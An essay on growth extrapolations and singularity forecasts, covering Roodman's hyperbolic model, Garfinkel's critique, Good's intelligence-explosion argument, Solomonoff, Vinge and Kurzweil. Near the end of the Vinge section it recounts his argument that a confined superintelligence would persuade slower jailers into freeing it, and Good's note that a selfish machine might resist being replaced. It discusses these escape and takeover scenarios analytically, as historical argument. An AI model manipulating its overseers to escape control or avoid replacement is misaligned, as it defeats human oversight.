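Critics have questioned the idea of a standard inventor. S. V. Tsirel objected that most inventions came from small countries in special periods, such as ancient Greece, Song China, Renaissance Italy and industrial England, while huge regions invented little. Kremer's assumption only needs to hold on average over long periods, but the objection makes it harder to believe that B stayed the same for millennia.

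The loop eventually stopped because higher output no longer led to more people. Output can still feed back into growth through investment, schooling and research, and machines might one day do the work that extra people used to do. That is a reason to fit the curve to output instead of population.

### Adding chance to the curve

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), did this in a paper dated June 2020, which he posted as a preprint in May 2026. His main innovation was in the handling of chance. The usual method draws a curve and treats each gap between curve and data as a separate error. In history, shocks carry forward. If an epidemic delays the wheel by a thousand years, output is lower in every later century, and on a hyperbola a smaller economy also grows more slowly. Roodman's equation is, informally,

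growth rate = s · y^B + δ + random shock,

where δ allows for depreciation and new shocks arrive at every instant. The result is a range of possible histories with a probability attached to each part of the range.

Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. He estimated B at 0.55 from these 12,000 years of data, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the simulations that start from 2019 output reach infinity by 2047, give or take about eight years. The estimated probability that output never explodes is around 10^(−69). No real forecast deserves that much confidence, and the calculation assumes that the equation is true and will stay true.

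The year depends on some choices about the data:

| Data used | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman "mildly" prefers the last row. He leaves out the period before 10,000 BCE because language probably changed how technology spreads. He thins out the recent annual data because booms and recessions, which soon reverse, can make the long-run feedback look weaker than it is. Both reasons are sensible, but the annual data are also the most detailed record of growth failing to accelerate, and using them postpones the explosion by about twenty years.

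### A two-week doubling on the way to infinity

With B at 0.55, the time left is always about 2.6 times the current doubling time. (The growth rate is 0.693 divided by the doubling time, and 1 / (0.55 × 0.693) is 2.62.) When the economy is doubling every two weeks, infinity is therefore 5.2 weeks away. The rest of the approach follows from the same rule:

| Speed of growth | Time before infinity |
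|---|---|
| 30% a year | 6 years |
| Doubling every year | 2.6 years |
| Doubling every month | 11 weeks |
| Doubling every two weeks | 5 weeks |
| Doubling every day | 2.6 days |

If the curve reached infinity at the end of 2047, growth would pass 30% a year in late 2041 and the two-week doubling would arrive in the last week of November 2047. By then the economy would be more than 20,000 times as large as in 2019.

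The 2047 date also implies faster growth than the economy had in 2019. The date was then 28 years away, so by the rule, with B at 0.55, the economy should have been growing by 1 / (0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year. It was growing by 2.9%. The fitted curve matches the level of output reasonably well, but its growth rate at the recent end is more than twice the actual rate. With Roodman's B and the 3.1% growth that the IMF expects for 2026, the explosion would be 59 years away, around 2085.

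The predicted date has also been getting later. As a check on his data, Roodman fitted the same model to only the figures up to 2000, and the median explosion date was 2031. Adding the data through 2019 moved it to 2047. If growth stays near 3%, the calculation from current growth will keep giving a date about sixty years away.

Roodman reports the misfit himself. He calculated where each observation fell in the range the model predicted from the previous observation. Output was progressively higher in that range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and progressively lower from 1960 onwards. The model assumes independent shocks, which should rarely produce such runs, and his statistical test rejects independence. When he repeated the exercise using only the data from before each date, growth looked even more unusually fast in the first century of industrialization and even more unusually slow since 1960.

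### What an infinite forecast could mean

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation must fail before then, and considers what it omits. Investment and invention take time, but in the equation every gain takes effect instantly. Correcting this removes the infinity, though output would still become, in his words, "stupendously big". The equation also holds fixed the share of income that society invests, but people would surely change their habits in an economy that doubled every month. It also leaves out the limits on energy and natural resources.

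To explore the last omission, Roodman simulated an economy in which production uses up a slowly renewing stock of resources. Growth accelerates as before, but the boom then exhausts the stock and output falls to zero. The same feedback can therefore end in collapse as easily as in abundance. He concludes that the human system is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and he names AI as the most plausible cause of a large further rise in output.

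He also argues that steady growth needs explaining more than acceleration does. In the standard economic model, growth settles at a constant rate because economists assume that technology or population grows at a constant rate. If every input instead depends on output, as it does over thousands of years, the economy in the model almost always either declines or accelerates. US income per person kept rising at about the same pace while population growth, the obvious candidate for a steady outside force, fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

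This is a good reason not to treat 3% growth as a law of nature, but a weaker reason to expect an explosion, because growth has been steady even if economists can't explain why.

### Garfinkel's objections

In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel published a critique of the whole approach, which led to a long online debate with Roodman, Paul Christiano and others. Garfinkel challenged the claim that, until the twentieth century, the economy's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size.

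One objection is that nobody knows ancient growth rates well enough to say. Roodman's paper supports this objection. Published estimates of early populations rarely differ by more than 30%, but that agreement is misleading because authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. One database gives margins of error of plus or minus 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. One of the early population figures that Hanson preferred, half a million people, seems to contain an arithmetic error. Roodman multiplied the inhabited area by the population density given in the source and got 9.65 million.

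The data on incomes are worse. Average income rose by about a fifth between AD 1 and 1000 according to De Long's method, but fell slightly according to Angus Maddison's later estimates. Roodman used Maddison's figures where they exist and otherwise assumed that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows incomes falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death left surviving Europeans better off.

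In Roodman's tests, errors of this size moved the date by only a few years. When he scaled all the figures down in proportion to their uncertainty, so that the oldest fell by almost two-thirds, the explosion moved from 2047 to 2050. Scaling them up moved it to 2043. But these tests shift all the ancient figures in the same direction, so they leave open Garfinkel's question of whether growth was picking up from one ancient century to the next, and particularly in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution.

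Garfinkel also argued that a rising curve does not prove continuous acceleration. If growth was slow and trendless until about 1750 and has been fast since, a regression would still show large economies growing faster than small ones, because every large economy in the data comes after the break. He complained that Kremer's main regressions show only that population growth has risen, which was already well known. He thought the most likely alternative to the hyperbola was that each era had a rough ceiling on growth, with no clean pattern below it. Before farming, changes in climate and human biology might explain most of the rises and falls in growth. Radiocarbon studies he collected also suggest that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions.

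Roodman first replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against a B of exactly 1, when any B above zero eventually leads to infinity. Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. He also thought Garfinkel was unfair to Kremer, who had checked whether the errors in his regressions were independent, a test that a badly wrong curve would tend to fail. But he accepted that the accelerations in growth may be best seen as episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. With data only up to 1700, his model gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820.

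Christiano defended the smooth reading because it is simpler. A model with three exponentials has more parameters, so any particular version of it starts out less probable and has to fit the data better to compensate. He could see why farming might cause a real break, since growing food and finding it are different sources, and the faster one eventually takes over. But he knew of no convincing reason to expect jumps in the past 10,000 years. A small region that outgrows the rest can produce an apparent jump in the world total even if its own growth was gradual. Another participant found the simplicity argument only mildly persuasive and thought that particular technologies explained the breaks better than vague talk of accumulating knowledge.

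Garfinkel showed that the record before 1700 cannot establish that growth was hyperbolic, and Roodman found in his own tests that a single smooth process doesn't fit either the Industrial Revolution or the decades since 1960. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that growth has been far faster in later periods, when the world's population and economy were larger, and there is a plausible mechanism for part of that increase.

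### Productivity in straight lines

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) provides evidence on the technological half of the mechanism. Economists usually measure technology by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The paper compares growth theory's assumption that this productivity rises by a roughly constant percentage with the alternative that it rises by a constant amount.

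US productivity since the Second World War fits growth by a constant amount better than growth by a constant percentage. If productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That increase was 2.5% at the start but only 1% sixty years later, when productivity had reached 2.5. Economists have long puzzled over the slowdown in productivity growth. On this account, the yearly gain never slowed, and they had mistaken a straight line for an exponential.

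Jones and colleagues tested how well the exponential and the straight line each forecast productivity ten years ahead, using US data from 1890 to 2022. They started with odds of nine to one in favour of the exponential. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s, but by the end of the period almost all the weight was on the straight line, whose average squared error was less than half as large. The straight line also did better in 22 of 23 countries. (The exception is Ireland in the text but Greece in the table of results.) South Korea and Taiwan grew in nearly straight lines even during their economic miracles, while the evidence for China was ambiguous.

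Adding a constant amount each year means B is −1 in the hyperbola's notation, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If modern technology behaves like this, its growth rate falls as it advances, and the feedback Kremer described is missing from the best-measured period of history.

The result applies to productivity, not to gross world product, which also grows through capital, labour and the spread of existing technology to poorer countries. Even if productivity grows linearly, investment makes output per hour curve upwards. The comparison also covered only two models, and the authors accept that they could not reject a third model that curved upwards more gently than an exponential.

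The linear trend also has breaks. The paper describes productivity at the technological frontier as rising along one line from 1650 to 1830, a steeper one until 1930, and a still steeper one since. In the American data, the yearly gain more than tripled between the early 1930s and 1950. The growth rate jumps at each break and then declines, which fits neither a hyperbola nor Hanson's exponentials. It is closer to another pattern Garfinkel had mentioned, in which growth slows within each era until a breakthrough revives it. The additive model could not have forecast the break of the 1930s, so its success since then is little evidence about whether AI, or anything else, will cause another.

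### What changes if history is a hyperbola and not a series of modes

Holden Karnofsky thinks the data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit to continuous acceleration. He argues on Cold Takes that using growth modes instead would leave his conclusions about whether growth could explode this century roughly unchanged. Both extrapolations lead to a dramatic acceleration and then to physical limits, though with growth modes the limits might not come until the next century. He adds that the theoretical case for AI causing explosive growth is separate from both curves, but would lose some support if history showed no acceleration.

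Roodman points out that Hanson's pattern would also end in a singularity, with output reaching infinity, if ever faster growth modes kept following one another. Suppose the next mode doubles the economy every 2.3 weeks and lasts for 7.6 doublings, as farming did, and that each later mode lasts as many doublings but is 144 times faster. The next mode would take about 17 weeks, the one after it less than a day, and the infinitely many later modes only minutes in total.

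They differ more in how much warning they imply. On a hyperbola with B at 0.55, each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, so the world economy completes a four-year doubling about six and a half years before it completes a one-year doubling. That is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. In the transition Hanson described, the economy goes from ordinary growth to annual doublings within three years.

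The hyperbola is easier to refute than the growth-modes model. If growth depends on size, a larger economy should be growing faster now, so each decade at 3% is evidence that the feedback has weakened or gone. Growth since the 1960s has therefore gone some way towards refuting the hyperbola, whereas the growth-modes model allows any number of steady decades before the next jump. A forecaster who is persuaded by Garfinkel's messier history cannot extrapolate either curve. Past growth then shows that large accelerations are possible, but not how fast the next one would be or when it would come, so a prediction has to be based on what the new technology can do.

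## Good and Vinge: from accelerating technology to machines that design machines

Growth curves can't show what would cause another acceleration. Since the 1960s, the usual proposed cause has been machines more intelligent than people. People had started using the word "singularity" in this discussion a little earlier, at first to refer to technology in general.

The mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer, used the word "singularity" in a conversation some time before his death in 1957. Ulam (1958), in the obituary *John von Neumann*, reported in one sentence that the conversation was about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which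 a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann meant the term in this strict sense.

Nothing in the sentence is about thinking machines. It follows von Neumann's remark that people might one day lose interest in science. His own writing on the subject was also about technology as a whole. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, he argued that the industrial revolution had been safe as long as it had more territory to spread into, and that this territory ran out in the first half of the twentieth century. Ulam adds that most of von Neumann's political forecasts were amazingly accurate, but that the calamity he expected soon after the Second World War never came.

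The idea of machines overtaking people is older than the word "singularity". In AI Magazine, Mahendra Prasad credits the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet with the first mathematical model of an intelligence explosion. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, quoted by Muehlhauser, predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world" and recommended destroying them all immediately. John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932) describes something like a singularity. But the argument people still discuss comes from I. J. Good.

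### Good's argument

Good was a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, he was already describing an "explosion" that would begin once people could use a machine to design a better one. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) suggested how people might build a machine that could design a better one. They would begin with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably match a human baby, and for a little more, the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would advance far faster than it ever had. "For what it is worth", Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

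The famous version appeared three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines for it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
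4. These machines would be better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, and would design better ones in turn.
5. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends just before this condition.

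Docility affects whether people could safely leave all further inventing to the machine, but not whether the explosion happens. The condition is also somewhat circular, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and would have to trust it before they knew how. Good nevertheless thought that building an ultraintelligent machine was urgent, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on doing so early. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but declined to guess about later ones, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

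### The premise Good left out

Step 4 does not follow from the first three. The first round is plausible, since a machine that is better than people at design should be able to improve on something people designed. But its successor has to improve on a better machine, after the easy improvements are gone. The argument needs the further premise that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find.

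Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine takes ten years to design a successor that works twice as fast, and that every later machine also doubles the speed of its designer. What happens next depends on how much harder the design problem becomes:

| Work needed for each new design | Length of successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 10, 5, 2.5 years ... | Infinitely many rounds within 20 years |
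| Twice as much | 10, 10, 10 years ... | Exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 10, 15, 22.5 years ... | Progress slows down |

Good's first three steps are true in every row of the table. Chalmers's *The Singularity* treats Good's paragraph as the basic argument for the idea. Yudkowsky later recast the argument as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", which makes the missing premise central. Most later disputes about diminishing returns are about which row is right.

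Good had seen part of the difficulty in 1962. He allowed that there might be a "ceiling" on machine intelligence. Machines would then translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but without the inspiration of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. In a footnote he wondered whether a brain, real or artificial, would become impossible to organise above a certain size, as companies and countries can. An editor of the volume added a note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

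*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) mentions two early experiments in getting programs to improve themselves, neither of them encouraging. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to get their General Problem Solver, a program from the first years of AI research, to improve its own methods, and failed. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several fields but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. These programs were so far below human ability that their failure is weak evidence about machines far above it.

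### Solomonoff's calculation

Ray Solomonoff had trained as a physicist and worked on how machines can learn general rules from data. He expected AI to succeed eventually, and he put numbers on what would follow. His calculation has four main assumptions:

- With the computer scientists of 1985, the cost of computing halves every four years.
- The rate of this fall is proportional to the number of researchers, so twice as many would halve the cost every two years.
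- A machine with the computing power of a human brain can do the work of one researcher.
- People spend a fixed sum on such machines every year.

Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the original human community counting as 1. Let x be the amount of computing that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending, in units such that R = 1 would buy the equal of the whole human community in one year at starting prices. Then

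dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c.

The first equation gives the number of researchers that the money adds, and the second the rate at which they make computing cheaper. For a community of size 1 to double x in four years, A must be (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives R(x − 1) = A(c² − 1)/2, so

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, its growth depends on c², so it follows a hyperbola with B equal to 1, the value Kremer derived for population. The loop resembles Kremer's, with machine researchers in place of people. More researchers make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more researchers. Falling birth rates ended Kremer's loop, but they would not prevent people from buying more machines.

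To get a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He took 10,000 such machines as the equal of the human computer science community, which made $100 billion. Forty years of halving every four years cuts a price about a thousandfold, so by 2025 the 10,000 machines would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year then gives R = 0.1, and c becomes infinite about 11 years later, in 2036. Solving his equation for the stages in between gives:

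| Years from the start | Research community | Time for computing costs to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 2 years |
| 8.7 | 5 | 10 months |
| 9.8 | 10 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | infinite | – |

Spending has surprisingly little effect on the wait. Solomonoff's figures are 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long. (An exact solution gives about 0.1 years less in each case.)

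Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He claimed only that the community seemed very likely to grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. But on his curve it reaches that size six weeks before infinity, when computing costs are halving every two weeks. A new kind of chip would then have to go from design to sale within days. If the equation broke down any earlier, it would no longer predict hundredfold growth on time.

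The second assumption is that every halving of cost takes four years of work by a community of the original size, however many halvings have come before. This puts a number on the premise missing from Good's argument. Solomonoff recognised that past progress had required one new technology after another, from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits. He thought that technologies already foreseen could reduce costs by several more orders of magnitude, but he admitted that his confidence in those not yet discovered was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

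In an afterthought he said that he might have underestimated the cost of human-level hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, but he thought another error might cancel this one. The parts of a large machine can share everything they know, while human scientists have to talk, so a machine n times as large should be much more than n times as productive. Good raised the opposite possibility in his footnote about unmanageably large brains. Neither of them had any data.

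The machines in this model become more numerous, as the workers do in Hanson's economy of brain emulations, but never cleverer than a human researcher. The infinity requires software for a human-level researcher, but not the more ambitious machines Solomonoff had in mind elsewhere in the essay. He expected the general theory behind that software to take between one and fifty years to develop. His estimates for each stage add up to a date between about 2015 and 2070 for a machine far more capable than the whole computer science community.

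### Vinge and the black hole

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time, as SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* records. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to an interview in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. It occurred to him there that once machines matched human intelligence, people would no longer supply the creative impetus, so its results would be in some sense unknowable.

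Vinge published the idea in the magazine Omni in January 1983. He wrote that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Physicists call that centre a singularity. The Long Now Foundation explains the comparison by citing Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down there. Vinge's analogy is therefore to the failure of a theory, and does not require any quantity to become infinite.

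Vinge had first noticed the problem as a novelist. He thought that a realistic story could no longer be set in an interstellar future, because superhuman minds would arrive first. An author who wanted to write about people more than a century ahead would have to include a nuclear war in between to hold technology back.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, developed this into a forecast for a symposium that NASA sponsored. He named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

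- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that wake up, together with their users, as a single superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

Vinge was more confident because there were several routes, though they are less independent than they look. The first three depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge observed in a note to a later reprint that the fourth does too, indirectly. He thought enhancing people might well be easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He guessed in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

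Vinge expected a rapid change by analogy with the step from animals to people. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such mental simulations faster still would be an equally large step. He added that there "seems no reason why" progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent minds on a still shorter timescale. This repeats step 4 of Good's argument, and Vinge's only support for it is that he sees no reason against it.

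Vinge knew of von Neumann's remark but thought it described something else, since von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only an excess of technical advances that society would never properly absorb. He also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a qualitatively better mind. A dog's mind run at enormous speed might live through a thousand years without gaining one human insight. Solomonoff's crowd of machine researchers would be superhuman only in the weak sense.

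How opaque the future would be is debatable. In an online debate collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one participant pointed out that animals cannot follow human thoughts but predict human behaviour well enough to survive. People might likewise draw simple conclusions about far greater minds, perhaps from general principles of selection and evolution. Vinge himself drew such conclusions, expecting these minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

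### The warning

Vinge admired Good's argument but thought that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". In Vinge's view, the kind of machine Good described would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, and thought that it might not be the most frightening one, considering how people treat animals.

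Vinge rejected the two obvious ways to keep a machine docile. The first is to lock it up with only a narrow channel to the outside. He asked readers to imagine being held by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the jailers, and within a few such years the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" to offer that led to freedom. The second is to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge believed that rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous kind. He thought competition would also defeat any law against building such machines, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage.

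The argument about rules is the weaker of the two, since it assumes that safety always makes a machine less capable. If an obedient machine were also more useful to its owners, competition would favour it. Vinge thought people could not prevent the singularity, but because they would start it, they could set its initial conditions and might influence its course.

### Dates that have passed and dates still to come

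Good's guess of 1978 failed, and so did his more careful forecast. In 1965 he had called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That wording allows for a nearly even chance of being wrong, so the forecast's failure is little evidence against the argument, which doesn't specify a date.

Vinge was more exact because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of October 2026, a little over four years of that range remain. He also said it would happen within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023.

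Vinge based his window mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which Ray Kurzweil later made the centre of his own version. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short, or about 33 doublings. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought it would arrive only after the hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

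Vinge said that if minds turned out to be much harder to build than he thought, people would see hardware improvement level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. He continued to take the possibility that he was wrong seriously, and in 2007 gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

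His forecast will be hard to score even in 2031. A machine that far surpassed everyone at everything would clearly fulfill it, but the third route requires only that people working with computers "may reasonably be considered" superhumanly intelligent, and a generous judge could have said that of the PhD with the workstation.

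## Kurzweil's Singularity and the objections to its utopian framing

Ray Kurzweil turned the hardware trend behind Vinge's dates into a general law of history and extrapolated it much further. He invented music synthesizers, text-recognition software and devices for blind people, and joined Google as a director of engineering in 2012. He expects AI to match people at everything by 2029 and the Singularity, which he writes with a capital S, to arrive in 2045, and he repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

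In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argues that growth rates would stay finite and would look infinite only to people who had not merged with their machines.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law holds that any evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to make the next. Early computers, for example, helped engineers design better ones. In a second feedback loop, people spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself increases.

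Kurzweil's best evidence is the price of computing. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The speed doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, account for only the last part of the series. The earlier parts cover electromechanical calculators and machines built from relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

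Each of these five technologies follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. As one levels off, engineers have more reason to develop another, which then takes over. Computing as a whole can therefore keep growing exponentially even though each technology eventually stalls. In 2001 Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to stall by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace them.

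He derives the curve from a small model. Let V be the computing that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at a rate k, then

dW/dt = c · e^(kt) · W,

and the logarithm of W grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. (The solution he prints has t² in the exponent, which rises more slowly, but his equations do lead to a double exponential.)

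A lot depends on the assumption that V is proportional to W. Kurzweil calls it conservative, because inventions usually multiply a computer's power instead of adding to it. If V rose exponentially with W, the model would reach infinity at a finite date. If each invention were harder to find than the last, growth could slow down. This is the premise missing from Good's argument again, and the model assumes an answer to it. The formula that Kurzweil fits to the twentieth-century data is

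log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

It implies the following:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2026 | 10^17 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2 × 10^24 | 8 months |

Kurzweil's forecast is slower than the others. In Solomonoff's model, the cost of computing halves every two weeks shortly before the model reaches infinity. On Kurzweil's curve, the cost would not halve that quickly until about 2280.

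To get dates from the curve, Kurzweil estimates the computing power of a brain. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. By his reckoning, $1,000 buys that much computing power around 2023 and as much as ten billion brains have in 2049. A tenfold error in the brain estimate would move the 2023 date by only about three years. He accepts that hardware is not enough, and expects the software to come mainly from copying the brain's design, with microscopic robots scanning it from inside by 2030.

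### What happens in 2029 and 2045

The 2029 forecast is that a machine will pass the Turing test, meaning that people can't tell it from a human in conversation. The 2045 date comes from a separate calculation in the 2005 book. Kurzweil expected that in the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy about as much computing as all human brains perform, and that the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the machines built in one year would have a billion times the capacity of humanity. He considered this change large enough to call the Singularity.

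Kurzweil chose the billionfold threshold, and the curve has no special feature at that point. If he had thought a thousandfold was enough, his date for the Singularity would have been about fifteen years earlier.

Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines, and so not be left behind by them. He predicts that the nonbiological part of human intelligence will predominate, and that by the end of the century it will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human mind. After the Singularity, he says, there will be no distinction between human and machine, or between physical and virtual reality. Later, he expects intelligence to spread from Earth and reorganise the matter of the universe into computers.

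Kurzweil also predicts that people will live as long as they want. The science writer Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), quotes Kurzweil's remarks at the South by Southwest festival in 2024. Kurzweil said that by 2029 a diligent person will get back a full year of life expectancy for every year that passes, and after that more than a year. He calls this longevity escape velocity. Asked whether anyone in the audience would live for five hundred years, he answered "Absolutely".

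Kurzweil's forecast about life extension is much weaker than the one about computing. Computers can suggest treatments, but showing that a treatment adds decades to human life takes a long time however fast the computers are. His record on aging is also poor so far. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024, when he would be in his mid-seventies, technology could restore him to a biological age of forty. His predictions about machines have been better. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, which happened in 1997, and in 1999 he predicted that drones would be common in war by 2009. Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, but some independent estimates are much lower.

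### Do history's milestones really speed up?

Kurzweil applies his law to technology in general, and to the evolution of life before it. He measures progress by the time between major innovations, which he says is halving every decade. From this he concludes that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. That figure is correct if all of each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end. If the rate rises continuously, the total is closer to 15,000 years.

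He also says that the world would make twenty years of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, and another twenty in the next seven. Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that this quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. Periods of 14, 7, 3.5 years and so on add up to 28 years, so progress would become infinite in 2028. The objection is fair to this popular version, but Kurzweil's underlying law doesn't imply that series. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the first four periods are 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the sum of all the periods has no limit.

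Kurzweil's evidence for general acceleration is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. With both scales logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line.

Becker thinks the line on Kurzweil's chart comes from the way people remember the past. We know many recent events and few ancient ones, much as someone on top of a skyscraper sees the nearby streets in detail and only a few landmarks in the distance. At one end of the chart, life begins roughly four billion years ago and the next milestone comes two billion years later, about half the time between the first event and the present. At the other end, the personal computer appears about 29 years before Kurzweil's book and the Web 14 years after that, again about half. If every gap is half the time remaining, infinitely many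 milestones crowd up against whatever year the chart is drawn. Someone who drew one in 1905, with the same sharp memory for recent inventions, would have found the crowding in 1905.

Becker also lists important events that Kurzweil left out, including gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease. Kurzweil had anticipated this kind of complaint by combining fifteen lists of key events from other sources, such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and he found the same acceleration. That is a good answer to the charge that he chose events to fit his line, but it doesn't address Becker's main point, since fifteen modern authors all look back from about the same date.

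The physicist Theodore Modis had merged those lists into 28 clusters of events, which Kurzweil reproduces, but Modis thinks they show that the rate of change is near its peak and will decline. He revisits this forecast in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* with twenty more years of data. If the trend were exponential, new milestones should have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he has seen none. He instead expects the next one around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

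This test could at least show Kurzweil's reading to be wrong, but the result depends on what Modis counts as a milestone. Another judge might include the smartphone or the rise of deep learning, and there is no agreed measure of importance to settle the matter. The price of computing is far better evidence than any list of milestones, because nobody has to judge its historical importance.

### S-curves and the cost of the next doubling

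Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Real growth follows a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, in which the growth rate depends on both how much growth has happened and how much remains:

size = ceiling / (1 + e^(−a(t − midpoint))).

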